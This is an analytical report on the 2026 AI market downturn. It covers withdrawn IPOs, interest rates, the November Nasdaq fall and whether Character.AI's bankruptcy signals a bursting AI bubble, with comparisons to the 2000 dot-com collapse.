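The IPO market had been strong earlier in the year. According to Huxiu, a fund that tracks newly listed companies gained 42% in the second quarter of 2026, which encouraged companies to ask for higher prices. The market weakened over the summer. The research firm Renaissance Capital blamed worries about a slowdown in AI spending, rising bond yields and renewed interest rate increases, according to AP's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026). The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September, to between 3.75% and 4%.

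Nasdaq had 46 IPOs in the third quarter, down from 76 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing*. But investors still funded a large, established supplier to the AI industry, the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix, which raised $26.5 billion in the United States that quarter, more than all the other operating companies combined. This helps explain why *لماذا يزدهر سوق الاكتتابات ويتراجع في الوقت نفسه؟* (Coben, 2026) described the IPO market as booming and collapsing at once.

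Investors were becoming nervous in October. A newspaper report about OpenAI's revenue unsettled AI stocks on about 8 October, the day before Firmus withdrew. On 13 October, a fall in chipmakers' shares took Asian markets to their lowest level in more than two months. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, had warned that day that a lack of financing could replace a shortage of parts as the industry's main bottleneck. A bank analyst quoted by Yang Chen called his remark the most direct cause of that day's fall in technology shares.

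Lenders were also charging some AI companies much higher interest. At one point, investors demanded over 10 percentage points more interest on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, than on safe debt. But SoftBank attracted strong demand in September for risky bonds to help pay for its investment in OpenAI, according to Goswami. He or she saw the weakness mainly in smaller deals further from the leading AI companies. Asian companies also kept speeding up construction of AI facilities, according to *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026).

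The largest one-day fall came after the bankruptcy. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. It rose 1.09% the next day. TMTPost's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* reported that before the US midterm elections, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, had put the chance of an Anthropic IPO in 2026 at almost 90%, and that they put it below 60% after shares fell.

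When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, some IPOs had failed and chip stocks were falling, but the sell-off of 5 November was more than three weeks away. Later accounts can easily confuse market conditions in October with those in November.

### Is Character.AI the first domino?

Koebler argued the day after the filing that the bankruptcy was "one of the first dominos to fall" in an AI bubble, a period in which investors pay far more for AI companies than their future profits can justify. In his view, Character.AI failed the way critics of AI had predicted. It spent huge sums on running its product, brought in little revenue and faced large legal bills after users came to harm. By the next day, the headline of Koebler (2026), *Character.ai Bankruptcy Is First AI Bubble Domino to Fall*, described the bankruptcy as the first domino, although Builder.ai had failed a year earlier.

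Character.AI was too small for its collapse to bring down other companies. Google, its largest creditor with a known claim, was owed just over $4 million. Character.AI's compute bill was about $84 million a year in 2026, while Firmus alone planned to borrow around $30 billion, so no large data centre business depended on Character.AI as a customer.

The stronger version of the argument is that Character.AI had the same weakness as the rest of the industry and ran out of money sooner. There is evidence that many AI companies spend more than they earn, and that the largest survive on new investment or on profits from other products. The Verge's *The AI industry's existential race for profits* (2026), a podcast episode, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as built on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and discusses whether they can become profitable in time. Epoch AI's estimates suggest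 that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue in 2025. MiniMax was still losing money in 2026. Google and Meta can pay for chatbots out of their advertising profits.

SoftBank borrows through bonds to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI pays for computing power, and companies like Firmus borrow to build the data centres that supply it. If OpenAI's revenue falls short of expectations, investors can lose money at each of these stages. An analyst cited by Huxiu said Firmus's debt could have reached about six times the operating earnings the company forecast for 2028.

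Revenue growth alone does not answer Koebler, because Character.AI's revenue had roughly doubled in little more than a year and the company still failed. The usual reply is nevertheless that the leading companies' revenue is growing fast. AFP's *OpenAI revenue gap report rattles AI stocks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI told its backers its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. That is about twice Sacra's estimate for February.

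The type of cost matters more. Anthropic earned more from its service in 2025 than it spent producing replies, and much of its overall loss came from training new models. It could in principle cut that spending if investors stopped funding it, though it would risk falling behind its rivals. Character.AI had much less left to cut, since it had already stopped building its own models and its compute still cost more than the company earned.

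The leading companies also have different customers. Businesses pay for AI that does useful work, while most Character.AI users paid nothing and came for entertainment. A free chatbot with many casual users might be in similar trouble, but one can learn little from Character.AI's accounts about a company that sells coding tools to banks.

Its legal problems were also unusual, since few startups face lawsuits over children's deaths and investigations by dozens of states. This is a weaker reply to Koebler, because Character.AI would have lost millions of dollars a month even without legal costs. It better explains why nobody rescued the company, since a business with the same losses but no lawsuits might have found an investor.

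Koebler is therefore right that the company's costs were too high for its revenue, but one bankruptcy cannot show that the same is true of AI in general. His case would be stronger if companies with paying business customers started to fail when investors stopped covering their losses. None of the October events was a failure of that kind.

### How does this compare with 2000?

Huxiu compared the withdrawn IPOs with the end of the dot-com bubble, when investors lost faith in internet companies. American companies withdrew or postponed 20 IPOs in the first quarter of 2000 and 85 in the second. According to one April report, only one of the 18 IPOs planned for that week had gone ahead on schedule.

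The search engine AltaVista was among the companies that postponed listing their shares, and it never managed to list them. It had about 19 million visitors a month at the end of that year but, as with Character.AI, a large audience did not guarantee it investors.

The six cases in 2026 came from several countries and industries, and the companies' reasons differed. On 14 October, before the November sell-off, Huxiu concluded that they were too few to show that an AI bubble was bursting, though investors had become less willing to pay early for future growth. In 2000, the wave of withdrawals came only after share prices had begun to crash, so the small number in October 2026 could not rule out a larger wave later.

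### Do the dates fit?

Character.AI had been losing money since at least 2024 and began looking for a buyer in August 2025, so a funding squeeze that began in September 2026 cannot explain either. The search ended without a deal in August 2026, before the first of the IPOs was withdrawn.

Money for AI was plentiful during most of those twelve months. MiniMax went public in January 2026. Firmus's private valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and August 2026. US venture capital funds gained 21.1% in 2025, their best result since 2021, according to figures cited by Huxiu. Investors were pickier about listed companies, since technology companies that went public in 2025 had lost an average of 7.3% by mid-December. But Character.AI was mostly approaching investment firms and possible partners, not trying to go public.

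It is harder to tell whether market events influenced the agreement with Disney on 18 September, which came two days after the interest rate increase and one day after Holtec postponed its IPO. The negotiations had probably begun before either event, and Disney had little reason to care about the market for nuclear power shares. The October events came too late to influence the agreement.

Character.AI did not mention market conditions among the causes it gave in the court application quoted by Bot Mutiny, which also suggests that its collapse was not part of a wider retreat. Firmus, Oura and Holtec all cited the market when they called off their listings. Character.AI had an obvious reason to do the same, because blaming investors would have been less embarrassing than admitting that it had never been comfortably profitable.

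### Could tighter funding have blocked a rescue?

The wider retreat from AI startups could have contributed to the collapse, though probably only at the very end. Character.AI was still negotiating with a second party in September, and published accounts do not explain why no deal followed. If that party needed to borrow or raise money from its own investors, higher interest rates and falling share prices may have deterred it.

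An investor rescuing Character.AI would have needed about $204 million to cover two years of losses at $8.5 million a month. That is more than the company raised in 2023. In a nervous market, an investor with that much money could more easily choose a safer company.

Higher interest rates alone would have reduced Character.AI's value only slightly. If an investor expects to sell a company in five years and rising rates lead them to demand a return of 21% a year instead of 20%, the most they should pay today falls by about 4%. The two winning bids were about 95% below the 2023 valuation.

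The auction shows little sign of fear, though fear could have had a larger effect than interest rates. The opening bid for the app came nine days after the November sell-off, and the cash price had more than doubled by 1 December. Both final bidders offered over $20 million. That is far less than the $1.5 billion AirTrunk wanted, and a venture fund can pay it without borrowing or waiting for the IPO market to recover.

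A calmer market might have drawn more bidders. If they had raised the app's cash price by half, creditors would have gained about $12 million, roughly what the company lost in six weeks at its August rate.
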